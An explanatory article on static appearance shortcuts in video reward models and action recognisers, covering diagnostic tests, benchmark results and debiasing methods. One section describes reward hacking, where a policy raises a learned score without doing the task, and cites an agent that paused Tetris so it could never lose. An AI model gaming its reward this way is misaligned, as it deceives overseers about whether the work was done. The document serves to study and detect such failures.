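# Static appearance shortcuts in video reward models and how policies can exploit them

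## What a video reward model is and what counts as a static shortcut

A video reward model is a learned model that takes a video and a task description and scores how well the behaviour in the video fulfils the task. The video may show a robot arm putting away dishes or a simulated agent walking through a house, or it may be a clip that a video generator produced from a text prompt. Developers use the scores to train the system that produced the behaviour, to pick the best of several attempts, and to filter recordings before training on them. The system being trained is called the policy. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A video generator trained on these scores is also a policy, and its output is the clip itself.

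Learned scores exist because success is often hard to define in code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to express "the egg is scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the idea often yields a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. A person could score each attempt by eye, but reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trains such policies, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A model that imitates the person's judgment takes much less of their time.

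### The training loop

Suppose a robot is given the instruction "close the drawer". Its policy chooses actions, and a camera records the attempt. The reward model scores how well the recording matches the instruction, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The cycle then repeats.

In Christiano and colleagues' system, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long while the policy trained. The system continually refitted the reward model to their choices, and the policy learned to maximize the reward that the model predicted. Some newer systems need no person during the policy's training. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a robot starts from a random policy, with no demonstrations and no other source of reward. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers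 in text or numbers, receives the goal sentence, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and ends with a progress value between −100 and 100. Software clips and rescales that value to produce the reward.

Video generators are trained in a similar loop, without the camera. The generator produces clips for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training moves the generator towards the higher-scoring ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *IsoVRBench* that a generator therefore improves only on the properties its reward model can detect. The same holds for the robot, because its learning algorithm receives only a number and nothing else in the loop checks the drawer. Schroeder and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived success, meaning a high predicted reward, from true success.

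### What the model returns

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods for robots, sorts reward models by the question their output answers. Three types of output matter most here.

A success detector estimates whether the task was completed. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) ask a VLM a question about a clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" A current example is the detector in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026). It takes an instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the last frame from any additional cameras, and returns the probability that the robot had finished the task by the end of the recording.

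A progress model estimates how far the task has advanced at each moment. Its training labels are often based on elapsed time. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) assigns frame *t* of an expert demonstration with *T* frames the target *t*/*T*, so the task counts as half done at the midpoint of the video.

A preference score says which of two videos fulfils the task better. The usual formula, which Christiano and colleagues took from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

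P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here R is the reward summed over a clip. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a preference score of 7 has no meaning by itself. One network can return all three outputs, as the *Robometer* network does.

A model's input also limits what it can judge. A single frame can show that a scene is compatible with the goal. Frames from before and after can show the direction of change, if the model knows their order. A full recording contains much more information, but a model won't necessarily use it. For example, a network that receives ten frames in order may have learned to treat them as unrelated images.

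### The drawer, opened and closed

This kind of failure is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on pasture but fails on a cow at the beach, because it has learned to detect grass. The classifier still does well on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs, because most of the cows in them also stand on grass.

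A video reward model can also use a static appearance shortcut, which means it relies on what single frames show (objects, scene, pose) when the task depends on what happened and in what order.

Suppose a robot hand holds the handle of a drawer and slides it open. Played backwards, the recording shows a drawer closing. Both videos contain exactly the same frames. Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, make the same observation about jars: without their order, the frames of "open jar" cannot be told apart from those of "close jar". Now let a reward model score each frame *f* separately against the instruction *g* and take the average:

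R(video, g) = (1/T) · [s(f₁, g) + s(f₂, g) + … + s(f_T, g)]

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the opening video and the closing video receive the same score, whether the instruction is "open the drawer" or "close the drawer". The model could still rank every drawer video above every video of a robot stacking cups, and it would then do very well on a benchmark whose wrong answers were mostly cup videos.

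Drawers are one of many examples. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists dozens of human actions whose meaning reverses when the video is played backwards, such as folding and unfolding, inserting and removing, plugging in and unplugging, and tying and untying.

However, real recordings are seldom perfect mirror images. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a door on the robot's own side that the robot can push closed but can open only by grasping the handle and pulling, so the two actions are only partly reversible. When the door is on the far side, the robot has to grasp the handle both to open and to close it, and the actions are fully reversible. A drawer is also only partly reversible if the robot pulls it open by the handle and pushes it shut. In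 that case, a single frame showing fingers around the handle suggests that the drawer is being opened. A model that relies on this cue would tell the two videos apart without using the direction of the drawer's motion, and it would fail on a robot that closes drawers by the handle.

### Background, foreground and final frame

Static cues come from different places in a video, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

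The background is the most familiar source of static shortcuts. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that labels a video "golf swinging" because it shows a golf course, even when the person is walking. It distinguishes this from foreground cues, such as a swimsuit for swimming or a guitar for guitar playing. These cues are also unreliable, since people can swim without swimsuits and hold a guitar without playing it. Replacing a video's background removes the golf course but leaves foreground cues like the guitar. In a robot video, the foreground cue would be the named object in view, or a gripper posed at the handle as if about to pull.

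The appearance of the final frame is a different kind of cue because it contains a little information about time. A model has to identify which frame came last to use it. A model that scores only the last frame will give the opened drawer and the closed drawer different scores, usually correctly, but it cannot take into account anything that happened earlier.

Some reward model errors are not static shortcuts. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain is still there. A reward model that scores by motion or elapsed time would still give the robot a rising score. Giving more weight to the last frame would fix this temporal shortcut.

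### When the last frame is legitimate evidence

Whether a static cue is a shortcut depends on the task. In a goal-state task, success depends only on the final state. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences in a common space. The reward is the similarity between the current image and a short description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A single image can show whether the robot is kneeling, and how it got into the pose does not matter for that instruction.

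"Close the drawer" is nearly as simple, except that the drawer may have been shut from the start. Du and colleagues handle this in their robot tasks by counting an attempt as a success if the first clip shows the task undone and the last clip shows it done, regardless of what happens in between. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), a work on scoring generated robot video, includes a judging prompt with a similar rule. A clearly established result can support a verdict of success even if some of the steps were hidden or fell between the sampled frames, but good appearance cannot justify that verdict without progress.

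A task is order-dependent if success depends on the direction, sequence or manner of events. "Open the drawer and close it again" ends where it began, so the last frame of a perfect execution looks like that of a robot that never moved. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for video generators, covers a related class called process-dependent tasks. Each has an explicit target, such as reaching the exit of a maze, and implicit constraints, such as not crossing the walls. A video passes if at least one sampled frame meets the target and every sampled frame respects the constraints. A judge who looked only at the end would accept a line that went through a wall.

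Small differences in an instruction can move a task from one class to the other. When Liang, Lin and colleagues label robot videos, they withdraw credit for a placement that must persist if the robot later undoes it, but they keep credit for a required action after the robot has moved on. Success at "leave the cup in the drawer" therefore depends on the final state, while success at "ring the bell" does not, and the final frame may show only a bell. Many household instructions, such as "close the drawer without slamming it", combine both kinds of requirement.

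Using a static cue is an error only when the cue doesn't reliably show whether the robot did the task as instructed. A shut drawer is good evidence for "close the drawer", but bad evidence if the drawer was already shut or the instruction also specified how to close it. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) states that a reward should respond to temporal changes that matter to the task and stay stable under visual changes that do not. A model that penalized every unfamiliar kitchen would fail this requirement, and so would one that ignored the order of events.

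The cue and the task usually occur together in ordinary recordings. Successful demonstrations show the right object, the right motion and the right ending, and Liang, Lin and colleagues note that a randomly drawn test set would contain few cases that separate them. A model could therefore achieve high accuracy on such a set using either the intended rule or the shortcut.

### From shortcut to reward hacking

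During training, a policy generates new videos for the reward model to score and makes more of whatever scored well. Reward hacking occurs when this raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective and a proxy reward, used because the true objective cannot be computed during training. Optimization shifts behaviour towards outputs that maximize the proxy while the true objective suffers. They trace this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as shortcut learning by agents. In their example, an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose.

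A static shortcut is a flaw in the reward model that can be measured before any policy exists, whereas reward hacking happens during training, if the policy learns behaviour that exploits the shortcut. A shortcut may go unexploited because the policy never produces the behaviour that would exploit it, or because doing the task properly is an easier way to get a high score.

### Four basic tests

Researchers look for static shortcuts by altering a video's timing while leaving its individual frames intact.

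The single-frame test replaces the video with one frame and measures how much of the model's accuracy remains. If most of it remains, either the model relies little on temporal information or the benchmark requires little of it.

The shuffle test scrambles the order of a video's frames or short segments and measures the change in score. For *IsoVRBench*, Li and colleagues cut each clip into six segments and rearrange them so that none stays in its original position.

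The reversal test plays the frames backwards and again measures the change in score. How the score should change depends on the action. Price and Damen sort actions into three groups. Some keep their label when reversed, and others swap labels with a partner, as opening and closing do. The rest produce either an action with a label outside the original set or a physically implausible video, such as one of a thrown object rising from the floor by itself.

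The hold test repeats frames to reduce or stop motion while each frame still looks normal. The *IsoVRBench* version keeps 8 to 12 frames and shows each one until the next, which turns smooth motion into jumps without changing the clip's length. In the most extreme version, a single frame fills the whole clip. Li and colleagues used this method in 2022 to isolate foreground cues.

The frame-averaging model from the drawer example would give the same score before and after a shuffle or a reversal. A model that scores only the last frame is harder to detect with these tests, because reversal puts a different frame at the end. The model's score therefore changes, sometimes in the right direction, even though it has used no motion.

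## How action classifiers succeed without using time

Much of the evidence on static shortcuts comes from action recognition, in which a classifier gives a short video one label from a fixed list, such as "playing violin" or "ski jumping". An action classifier has no instruction to check and no policy to train, so it is a simple way to test whether a video network uses the order of events.

### Why training favours the scene

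Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss does not depend on how the classifier arrived at *p*. If almost every basketball clip shows a basketball court, a classifier that detects courts will give "playing basketball" a high probability. Learning how the players move can then lower the loss only a little further.

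Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much the scene gives away in UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 clips of 101 actions. They took a network that recognizes types of places, fed its features to a simple linear classifier, and trained that classifier to name the action. It was right 59.7% of the time, against 1.0% for random guessing. They define the scene bias of a dataset as

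B = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy from guessing)

which comes to log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09 for UCF101. The value would be 0 if the scene were useless for predicting the action. This is a property of the dataset: it shows that a network could get far by recognizing scenes, not that any particular network does so.

Some of the correlation between actions and settings comes from real life, where people mostly swim in water. The way researchers collect videos may add to it. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues) points out that dataset builders often choose the list of actions first and then search for matching videos, so the search engine influences which examples they find.

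The starting weights can also favour appearance. I3D, a leading video network of the late 2010s, uses 3D filters, which look at the same patch of the image in several consecutive frames. Its designers set the starting weights of these filters by repeating an image classifier's 2D filters along the time axis. In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) examined the filters after training on Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips covering 400 human actions. In the lowest layers, the weights for the preceding and following frames were clustered near zero, so these layers mostly processed each frame by itself. Only the higher layers made much use of neighbouring frames.

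### Playing the clips backwards

Xie and colleagues also trained I3D on clips in their normal order, then tested it on clips in normal and reversed order. As a control, they built I2D, which replaces every 3D filter with a 2D one and so should be unaffected by the direction of time. They ran the test on Kinetics and on Something-Something, which has 174 classes of simple physical actions such as "Pushing something from left to right". The percentages below are top-1 accuracy, the share of clips for which the network's first choice was correct.

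| Test clips | I3D (%) | I2D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, played forwards | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Kinetics, played backwards | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| Something-Something, played forwards | 45.8 | 34.4 |
| Something-Something, played backwards | 15.2 | 35.2 |

Reversing the videos did not change I3D's accuracy on Kinetics. This is limited evidence of a shortcut, because some actions, such as playing the violin, keep their label when reversed, and a classifier that fully understood the motion should give the same answer. Reversal also preserves the speed and amount of movement, so I3D's lead of about four points over I2D may come from motion whose direction does not matter.

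On Something-Something, I3D lost two-thirds of its accuracy when the clips were reversed and fell well below I2D. Part of that loss is probably due to correct recognition, since a reversed "left to right" clip shows something moving from right to left, and a network that reports this is marked wrong. The same architecture depended on the direction of time on this dataset but not on the other. Even on Something-Something, though, I2D reached 34.4% without using direction, while guessing among 174 classes would give less than 1%.

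### A fairer single-frame test

The obvious way to test a video network on a single frame is to repeat that frame until it fills the clip. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tried this on C3D, a 3D network that takes 16 frames at a time. Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. These drops of about 25 and 15 points don't necessarily measure how much C3D relied on motion.

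Huang and colleagues argue that this overstates the role of motion, because accuracy could drop for two other reasons. C3D was trained on moving clips, so any frozen clip was unfamiliar input. A frame chosen without regard to its content may also miss the moment that identifies the action.

They corrected for both without changing C3D. First, they trained a generator to turn a still frame into a 16-frame clip that produces much the same activations in C3D as the real clip. The generator never saw action labels or any motion from the clip being tested, so any movement it added was a guess based on the still image. Second, they passed several candidate frames through the generator and C3D one at a time and, without using the order of the frames, kept the one that led to the most confident prediction.

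The accuracy gap between full videos and still frames shrank from 25 points to 6 on UCF101 and from 15 to 5 on Kinetics. Huang and colleagues treat the remaining gaps as upper bounds on how much motion contributes to C3D's accuracy. But the comparison slightly favors still frames, because the selector gets several attempts at each clip and the full video gets one.

The averages also hide large differences between actions. For around 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics, accuracy without motion came within one point of accuracy on the original video. "Walking with dog" was one of them, since a visible dog is nearly enough to identify the action. Classifiers still needed real motion to recognize push-ups and juggling.

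### Shuffled clips shown to people

If shuffling a video's frames does not change a network's prediction, the network may be failing to use their order, or the action may be recognizable without it. In 2021, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing people on shuffled videos.

Playing shuffled frames as a video would have created false, jerky motion, so the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, with the other half black, like a slide show. Viewers chose among 5 to 15 related actions. For a cooking video, for example, the alternatives were other cooking actions. The researchers looked for classes that people recognized more than 70% of the time in the correct order, but for which accuracy dropped by at least 40 points for Kinetics or 60 for Something-Something after shuffling. They also added classes that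 viewers often confused with these, because a test of "plugging in" needs "unplugging" as an alternative.

Showing people clips with shuffled frames identified 50 "temporal" classes, 32 from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something. Shuffling reduced recognition of ski jumping by 73 points. Viewers often mistook playing cards for shuffling cards and had trouble telling sneezing from yawning. They could recognize most classes in both datasets without the correct frame order, including many in Something-Something, whose designers had tried to prevent objects from giving away the action.

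Sevilla-Lara and colleagues compared networks on these 50 classes and on 50 static ones. I3D had the highest accuracy over all classes, 57.4%, but it was only 3.6 points more accurate on temporal classes than on static ones. R3D, another 3D network, had slightly lower overall accuracy but a larger difference of 5.2 points. They suspect that I3D's image-based starting weights favoured static classes. Ranking networks by overall accuracy can therefore place the one that is better at images first.

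Changing the training data also changed what the network learned. One network trained on 40 temporal classes and another on 40 static classes, then only the last layer of each was adapted to ten unseen classes. The network with temporal training did much better on unseen temporal classes and about equally well on unseen static ones. Its accuracy also dropped much more when the test frames were shuffled. The architecture could learn to use frame order, but ordinary training had not developed this ability.

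### Motion without appearance

Shuffling a clip's frames destroys the motion but keeps each frame's appearance. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) introduced the Appearance Free Dataset (AFD), which removes appearance and keeps the motion by recreating every UCF101 clip with moving random dots.

To make a video that shows an action only through motion, researchers fill the first frame with random coloured pixels. They use a program to estimate the original video's optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each part of the image moves between two frames. They then move the random pixels by the same amounts, fill any gaps this leaves with pixels from the initial noise, and repeat for each new frame. Each frame looks like noise, but when the clip plays, the moving patches reveal a person doing, for instance, jumping jacks.

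To check whether single AFD frames leak appearance information, an image classifier was trained on single frames. It reached 65.6% accuracy on ordinary UCF101 frames and 1.1% on AFD frames, which is about chance. It reached 29.4% on images of the optical flow, because the moving region shows the person's outline. AFD removes that outline from single frames, but it reappears when the video plays, so a network could still use shape recovered from motion.

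Ilic and colleagues trained video networks separately on the original clips and on the noise clips:

| Network | Original UCF101 (%) | AFD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, single frame | 65.6 | 1.1 |
| MViT | 82.9 | 39.8 |
| SlowFast | 82.9 | 55.4 |
| SlowFast's fast branch alone | 50.5 | 45.9 |
| X3D M | 81.5 | 58.2 |
| E2S-X3D, with optical flow | 85.7 | 73.9 |

The networks were trained on the noise clips, so these results measure what each architecture can learn from motion alone. They do not show how much each architecture relies on motion in ordinary video. Most networks learned a good deal from the noise clips but scored at least 25 points lower than on the original clips.

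Ten people served as a human baseline on five visually similar actions. They recognized 89.8% of the noise clips, while the best existing network recognized 71.5%. People made most of their errors on videos with sudden, fast camera movement.

E2S-X3D, which the researchers designed, has one stream for ordinary images and another for precomputed optical flow. It reached 90.8% on the five-action test. When the researchers fed ordinary images into both streams instead, accuracy on the full AFD fell by 30.7 points, so the improvement came from the explicit motion input and not the extra capacity of a second stream.

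### Measuring cues inside the layers

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to measure what information a network carries internally, which accuracy doesn't show. The method compares the network's responses to pairs of related videos.

In a dynamic pair, both videos show the same movement but differ in artistic style, which changes colour, brightness and texture. In a static pair, the style is the same but the frames are in different random orders. The researchers feed both videos in each pair to a trained network and record the activity of each unit, or channel, in a layer. A unit that reacts to motion should respond similarly to both videos in a dynamic pair, and a unit that reacts to appearance should respond similarly to both videos in a static pair.

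For each type of pair *F*, they compute the correlation between the two responses across many pairs and average it over the units in the layer. This gives a value *S_F*. A softmax then turns these values into shares of the layer:

share of F = exp(S_F) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical))

The identical term comes from comparing a video with itself, so its correlation is always 1. This term is also why the static and dynamic shares do not add up to 100%.

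A single-stream network with a low frame rate, trained on Kinetics, had a static share of 38.4% and a dynamic share of 21.4% in its last layer. These shares come from a softmax, which compresses the difference between them. Working backwards through the formula gives average correlations of about 0.95 and 0.37, so scrambling the frames barely changed the network's final representation, while changing the visual style altered it a lot. Almost all single-stream networks, including transformers, had a similar static bias. I3D had about the same dynamic share as a network with only 2D filters.

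Kowal and colleagues also classified individual units as static, dynamic, both or neither, using a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold. Most networks trained on Kinetics had static units and units that were both, but hardly any that were only dynamic.

The method's correlations show that information is present in a layer, but not that the final decision depends on it. Changing the style also leaves much of an object's shape intact, so some units counted as dynamic may be responding to outlines. If so, these figures understate the static bias.

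### Swapped backgrounds and frozen foregrounds

Li and colleagues, who gave the golf-course example above, built two sets of altered test videos to locate the static cues in the image.

The first, SCUBA, tests for background cues. For each frame *x_t*, a mask *m_t* marks the foreground, mainly the person. The new frame combines that foreground with an unrelated background image *z*:

new frame = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · z

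The backgrounds are photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. A network that relies on the foreground should still recognize the action. Crowdworkers confirmed the labelled action in 96% of the altered UCF101 videos, 86% of those from HMDB51 (a dataset of 51 actions) and 85% of those from Kinetics.

The second set, SCUFO, tests for foreground cues. Each clip is a single frame from a SCUBA video, repeated. It contains neither the original background nor any motion, so a correct answer must come from the person's pose, clothes or equipment. High accuracy on SCUFO therefore suggests static foreground bias.

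On Kinetics, a video transformer called Swin-T scored 74.0% on the original test videos, 41.7% on SCUBA and 18.2% on SCUFO. The drop on SCUBA doesn't measure background bias alone, because cut-out people on striped backgrounds also look unlike anything in the training videos. The SCUFO score is stronger evidence that the model relies on static appearance, since the clips are frozen and guessing among 400 classes would give only 0.25%.

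Li and colleagues combine the SCUBA and SCUFO sets into a metric called contrasted accuracy. A network earns a point only if it names the action correctly in the SCUBA video and incorrectly in the matching SCUFO video. The metric is meant to count correct answers that depend on motion.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested newer models on a similar dataset, in which a person performing one action appears against the background of another, so it is possible to count how often a model predicts the background's action. CLIP, given only the middle frame, predicted the person's action in 4.3% of the videos and the background's in 15.1%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time.

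InternVL3, a vision-language model, also chose from five possible answers. The version with 8 billion parameters chose the person's action in 40.3% of cases and the action that matched the background in 48.8%. With 78 billion parameters, the figures were 45.7% and 48.4%, so the larger model made fewer errors of other kinds but nearly as many background errors. Giving the model more frames reduced background errors.

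### Training against static cues

One way to reduce the bias is to penalize a network for carrying scene information. Choi and colleagues attached a scene classifier to their action network during training. They trained the classifier to identify the place from the network's features, and trained the network to recognize the action while making the classifier fail. They also covered the people in some videos and trained the network to be as uncertain as possible about the action in those videos.

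The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, with chance at 0.3%. After further training on other datasets, the new network scored 56.7% on HMDB51, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary network, and 20.5% compared with 18.0% on Diving48, a dataset of 48 types of dive. The gain was only one point on UCF101, where the scene predicts the action well. Across the test splits of the three datasets, the relative improvement tended to be larger where scene bias was smaller (a correlation of −0.90). But the method addresses only scene cues, so cues from objects and people remain.

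Later methods that replace backgrounds during training have a similar limitation. Li and colleagues found that one of them, FAME, raised Swin-T's accuracy on SCUBA but also on SCUFO, where a higher score is worse. FAME had apparently reduced the network's background bias but increased its foreground bias.

Their own method, StillMix, works without locating the cue. It first trains an image classifier on single frames, then collects the frames this classifier labels most confidently. When training the video network, it blends one of these frames into every frame of a different video and keeps that video's label. The still frame then no longer predicts the label, so training does less to reinforce reliance on it.

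*ALBAR*, by Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), directly trains the network not to rely on static appearance. For every training clip, it makes a frozen copy by repeating one frame. It rewards the network for predicting the correct action from the moving clip and penalizes it for predicting the same action from the frozen one. Another term pushes the predictions for the frozen clip towards equal probabilities for all actions, and a further term stabilizes training. The table gives results for Swin-T on HMDB51.

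| Training method | Original test (%) | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%, lower is better) | Contrasted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| StillMix | 74.8 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 |
| ALBAR's frozen-clip penalty alone | 72.6 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| ALBAR, complete | 72.8 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 53.2 |

The original test would not have revealed these differences, because all five results lie within about two points of one another.

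The fourth row shows a weakness of contrasted accuracy. With the penalty alone, the network became slightly worse at recognizing actions on new backgrounds, yet its contrasted accuracy rose by more than 14 points. Fioresi and colleagues explain that the network still learned the static correlations, but also learned to give a wrong answer whenever a clip was frozen. The term for equal probabilities exists to prevent this. Even for the complete method, most of the lead over StillMix comes from lower accuracy on frozen clips, and less than two points come from better recognition on SCUBA.

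Fioresi and colleagues also found a shortcut inside the SCUBA test for UCF101. Its masks were rectangular boxes around the people, so they included some of the original background. In a skiing clip, snow was still visible around the skier. A network could use the snow to get the right answer and appear free of background bias.

They replaced the boxes with masks that follow the person's outline and checked each video by hand. The ordinary network's SCUBA accuracy dropped from 42.3% in the old test to 18.8% in the corrected one. StillMix had led ALBAR in contrasted accuracy by 54.9% to 47.9% in the old test, but ALBAR led by 26.2% to 24.4% in the corrected one. Leaked background probably explains most of the drop, though the tighter masks may also remove equipment that legitimately helps identify an action.

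*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) instead tries to extract motion features that are statistically independent of static ones. With all these methods, researchers must decide how much static information to remove. When Zhou and colleagues removed the background completely, background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on 50 ordinary Kinetics classes dropped from 49.9% to 23.5%. Giving a network both the original video and the cut-out person preserved ordinary accuracy but reduced background errors by less than four points. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that ALBAR assumes no static information is useful, an assumption that would be wrong for a goal-state task.

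### Datasets and networks for which time matters

Static bias in video networks is avoidable. Something-Something is the clearest example among the datasets, as I3D's sharp drop in accuracy on reversed clips showed. Kowal and colleagues confirmed this for the dataset's second version, using a network that samples frames at a high rate. When the network was trained on Kinetics, its last layer had a static share of 30.9% and a dynamic share of 27.3%. When it was trained on Something-Something, the static share was 21.9% and the dynamic share was 31.6%.

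Architecture also affects how much dynamic information a model encodes. SlowFast processes the same video in two branches, a slow one with few frames and a fast one with many. Kowal and colleagues found a significant number of units specialized for dynamic information in the fast branch, and more when it trained together with the slow branch than when it trained alone. Connections between the branches also carried some dynamic information into the slow branch.

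A dataset can offer few background shortcuts and still not require a network to follow a sequence, as Diving48 illustrates. It was designed to test long-term motion, and because its dives take place in similar surroundings, its scene bias is only 1.26, compared with 4.09 for UCF101. But when Kowal and colleagues trained and tested networks on shuffled frames, accuracy held up well on Diving48 and Kinetics, and fell much further on Something-Something. A network might be able to identify a dive from a collection of body positions, even out of order.

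Recent work still finds that appearance features leave out a lot of motion. *The TIME Machine* (2026) develops a representation of motion alone and adds it to CLIP features from four frames. This raised accuracy on Something-Something V2 by 13.0 points to 31.6%. It added 14.2 points on Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of skilled human activities, but only 2.1 on Diving48.

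## Whether video-language models use the order of events

Most current video reward models are built from vision-language models (VLMs). Developers either train a VLM further to output scores or prompt it for a verdict. If the VLM judges a drawer by how it looks in one frame, the reward model will do the same unless the further training corrects this.

Action classifiers can often ignore frame order without losing accuracy. This shortcut might work less often for VLMs, because questions in ordinary language can be about causes, sequence or speed.

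### One frame against many

Two experiments from 2022 showed that video-language models could perform well without using the order of events. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2022) trained a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame per video at each training step. At test time, the model encoded 12 or 32 frames separately and compared them all with the text, with no information about their order.

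One task was to find the video that matches a text. On DiDeMo, a collection of Flickr videos, the single-frame version of Singularity ranked the right video first for 47.4% of texts. Frozen, which trained on four frames per video with a similar amount of pretraining data, did so for 31.0%. These models differ in more than their number of frames, so a fairer comparison is with a four-frame version of Singularity that also had a module for frame order. That version reached 49.2%. With more pretraining data, the single-frame version was slightly ahead, at 53.9% to 53.1%.

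Lei and colleagues then built a harder task from Something-Something that required models to learn about the order of events, using texts that describe an action without naming the objects. The single-frame model ranked a matching video first for 42.0% of these texts, and the four-frame version did so for 77.0%.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, tested how well a model can do on video-language tasks using a single well-chosen frame. Their "atemporal probe" takes a handful of frames in random order and encodes each with CLIP, the image-and-sentence model mentioned earlier. A small network, which has no information about the frames' positions, picks one frame, and the probe chooses the answer whose text CLIP places closest to that frame. Training teaches the small network which frame to pick and leaves CLIP unchanged.

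On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model chooses among five captions for a video, the probe scored 93.2%. The best video model in the comparison scored 92.1%, and CLIP with a single unselected frame scored 84.8%. On NExT-QA, a benchmark designed to test understanding of causes and the order of events, the probe scored 49.2%, close to the 49.7% scored by HGA, a model that uses motion features.

Buch and colleagues next used several probes to find the NExT-QA questions that one frame could not answer. On these, the probe fell to 20.2%, about the level of guessing, while HGA scored 44.1%. The probe scored low partly because of how they selected the questions. But HGA's lead shows a real difference between the two models that was not visible in their scores on the full benchmark.

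### Questions that one frame can answer

Many legitimate questions about a video can be answered from one frame. Buch and colleagues found that counting questions often needed only a frame with all the items in view, and that one "causal" question needed only a clear view of a child on a cycle. A model is not wrong to answer such questions from one frame, so a high single-frame score may reflect the benchmark's choice of questions rather than a flaw in the model.

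*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, supports much of this objection. It used up to 300 questions from each benchmark. On the 51 benchmarks used to test frame order, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were out of order. With only a single frame, models came within five percentage points of their full-video accuracy on just 8 of 78 benchmarks. Answering the questions in current benchmarks therefore often requires the content of several frames, but seldom requires knowing their order.

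For some benchmarks, this is not a defect. Fifteen failed the audit only because accuracy held up when the video was shuffled or cut to a tenth of its length, and none of these was mainly about time. However, shuffling also preserved more than 90% of the accuracy on six of the 15 benchmarks whose designers claim to test temporal reasoning. On TemporalBench, a 2024 benchmark for fine-grained temporal understanding, it preserved 98%.

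*TempCore* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring whether it matters which frames a model sees. The right frames clearly helped on only 5.6% of questions in MVBench, which has short videos, and 29.7% in Video-MME, which has longer ones. *TempCore* recommends reporting temporal performance separately, since recognizing objects and scenes is also useful.

The objection is a valid criticism of the benchmarks, but it does not show that the models use the order of events. If a question does not depend on order, a correct answer cannot show whether the model would have noticed the order when it mattered. Training on such questions also does little to teach a model about order.

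### Pairs of videos that differ only in time

Later benchmarks separate the two explanations by pairing videos. Suppose one video shows a drawer opening, another shows the same drawer closing, and the question for both is "Does the drawer open?" A model that uses only what the videos have in common must give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right, for an accuracy of 50%. If the benchmark gives credit only when both answers are right, the model scores 0%, while random guessing would score 25%.

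*TempCompass* (2024) was an early benchmark of this kind. Its "conflicting" videos share the same static content but differ in one temporal aspect, such as speed or direction of playback. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) tested models on 1,000 short videos with captions. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored about 50%, compared with about 90% for people.

The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark followed in 2025, with 55,000 questions about physical events. Its main metric gives credit for a pair only if both answers are correct (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). The best model then available scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9% (*Embodied AI Agents*, 2025).

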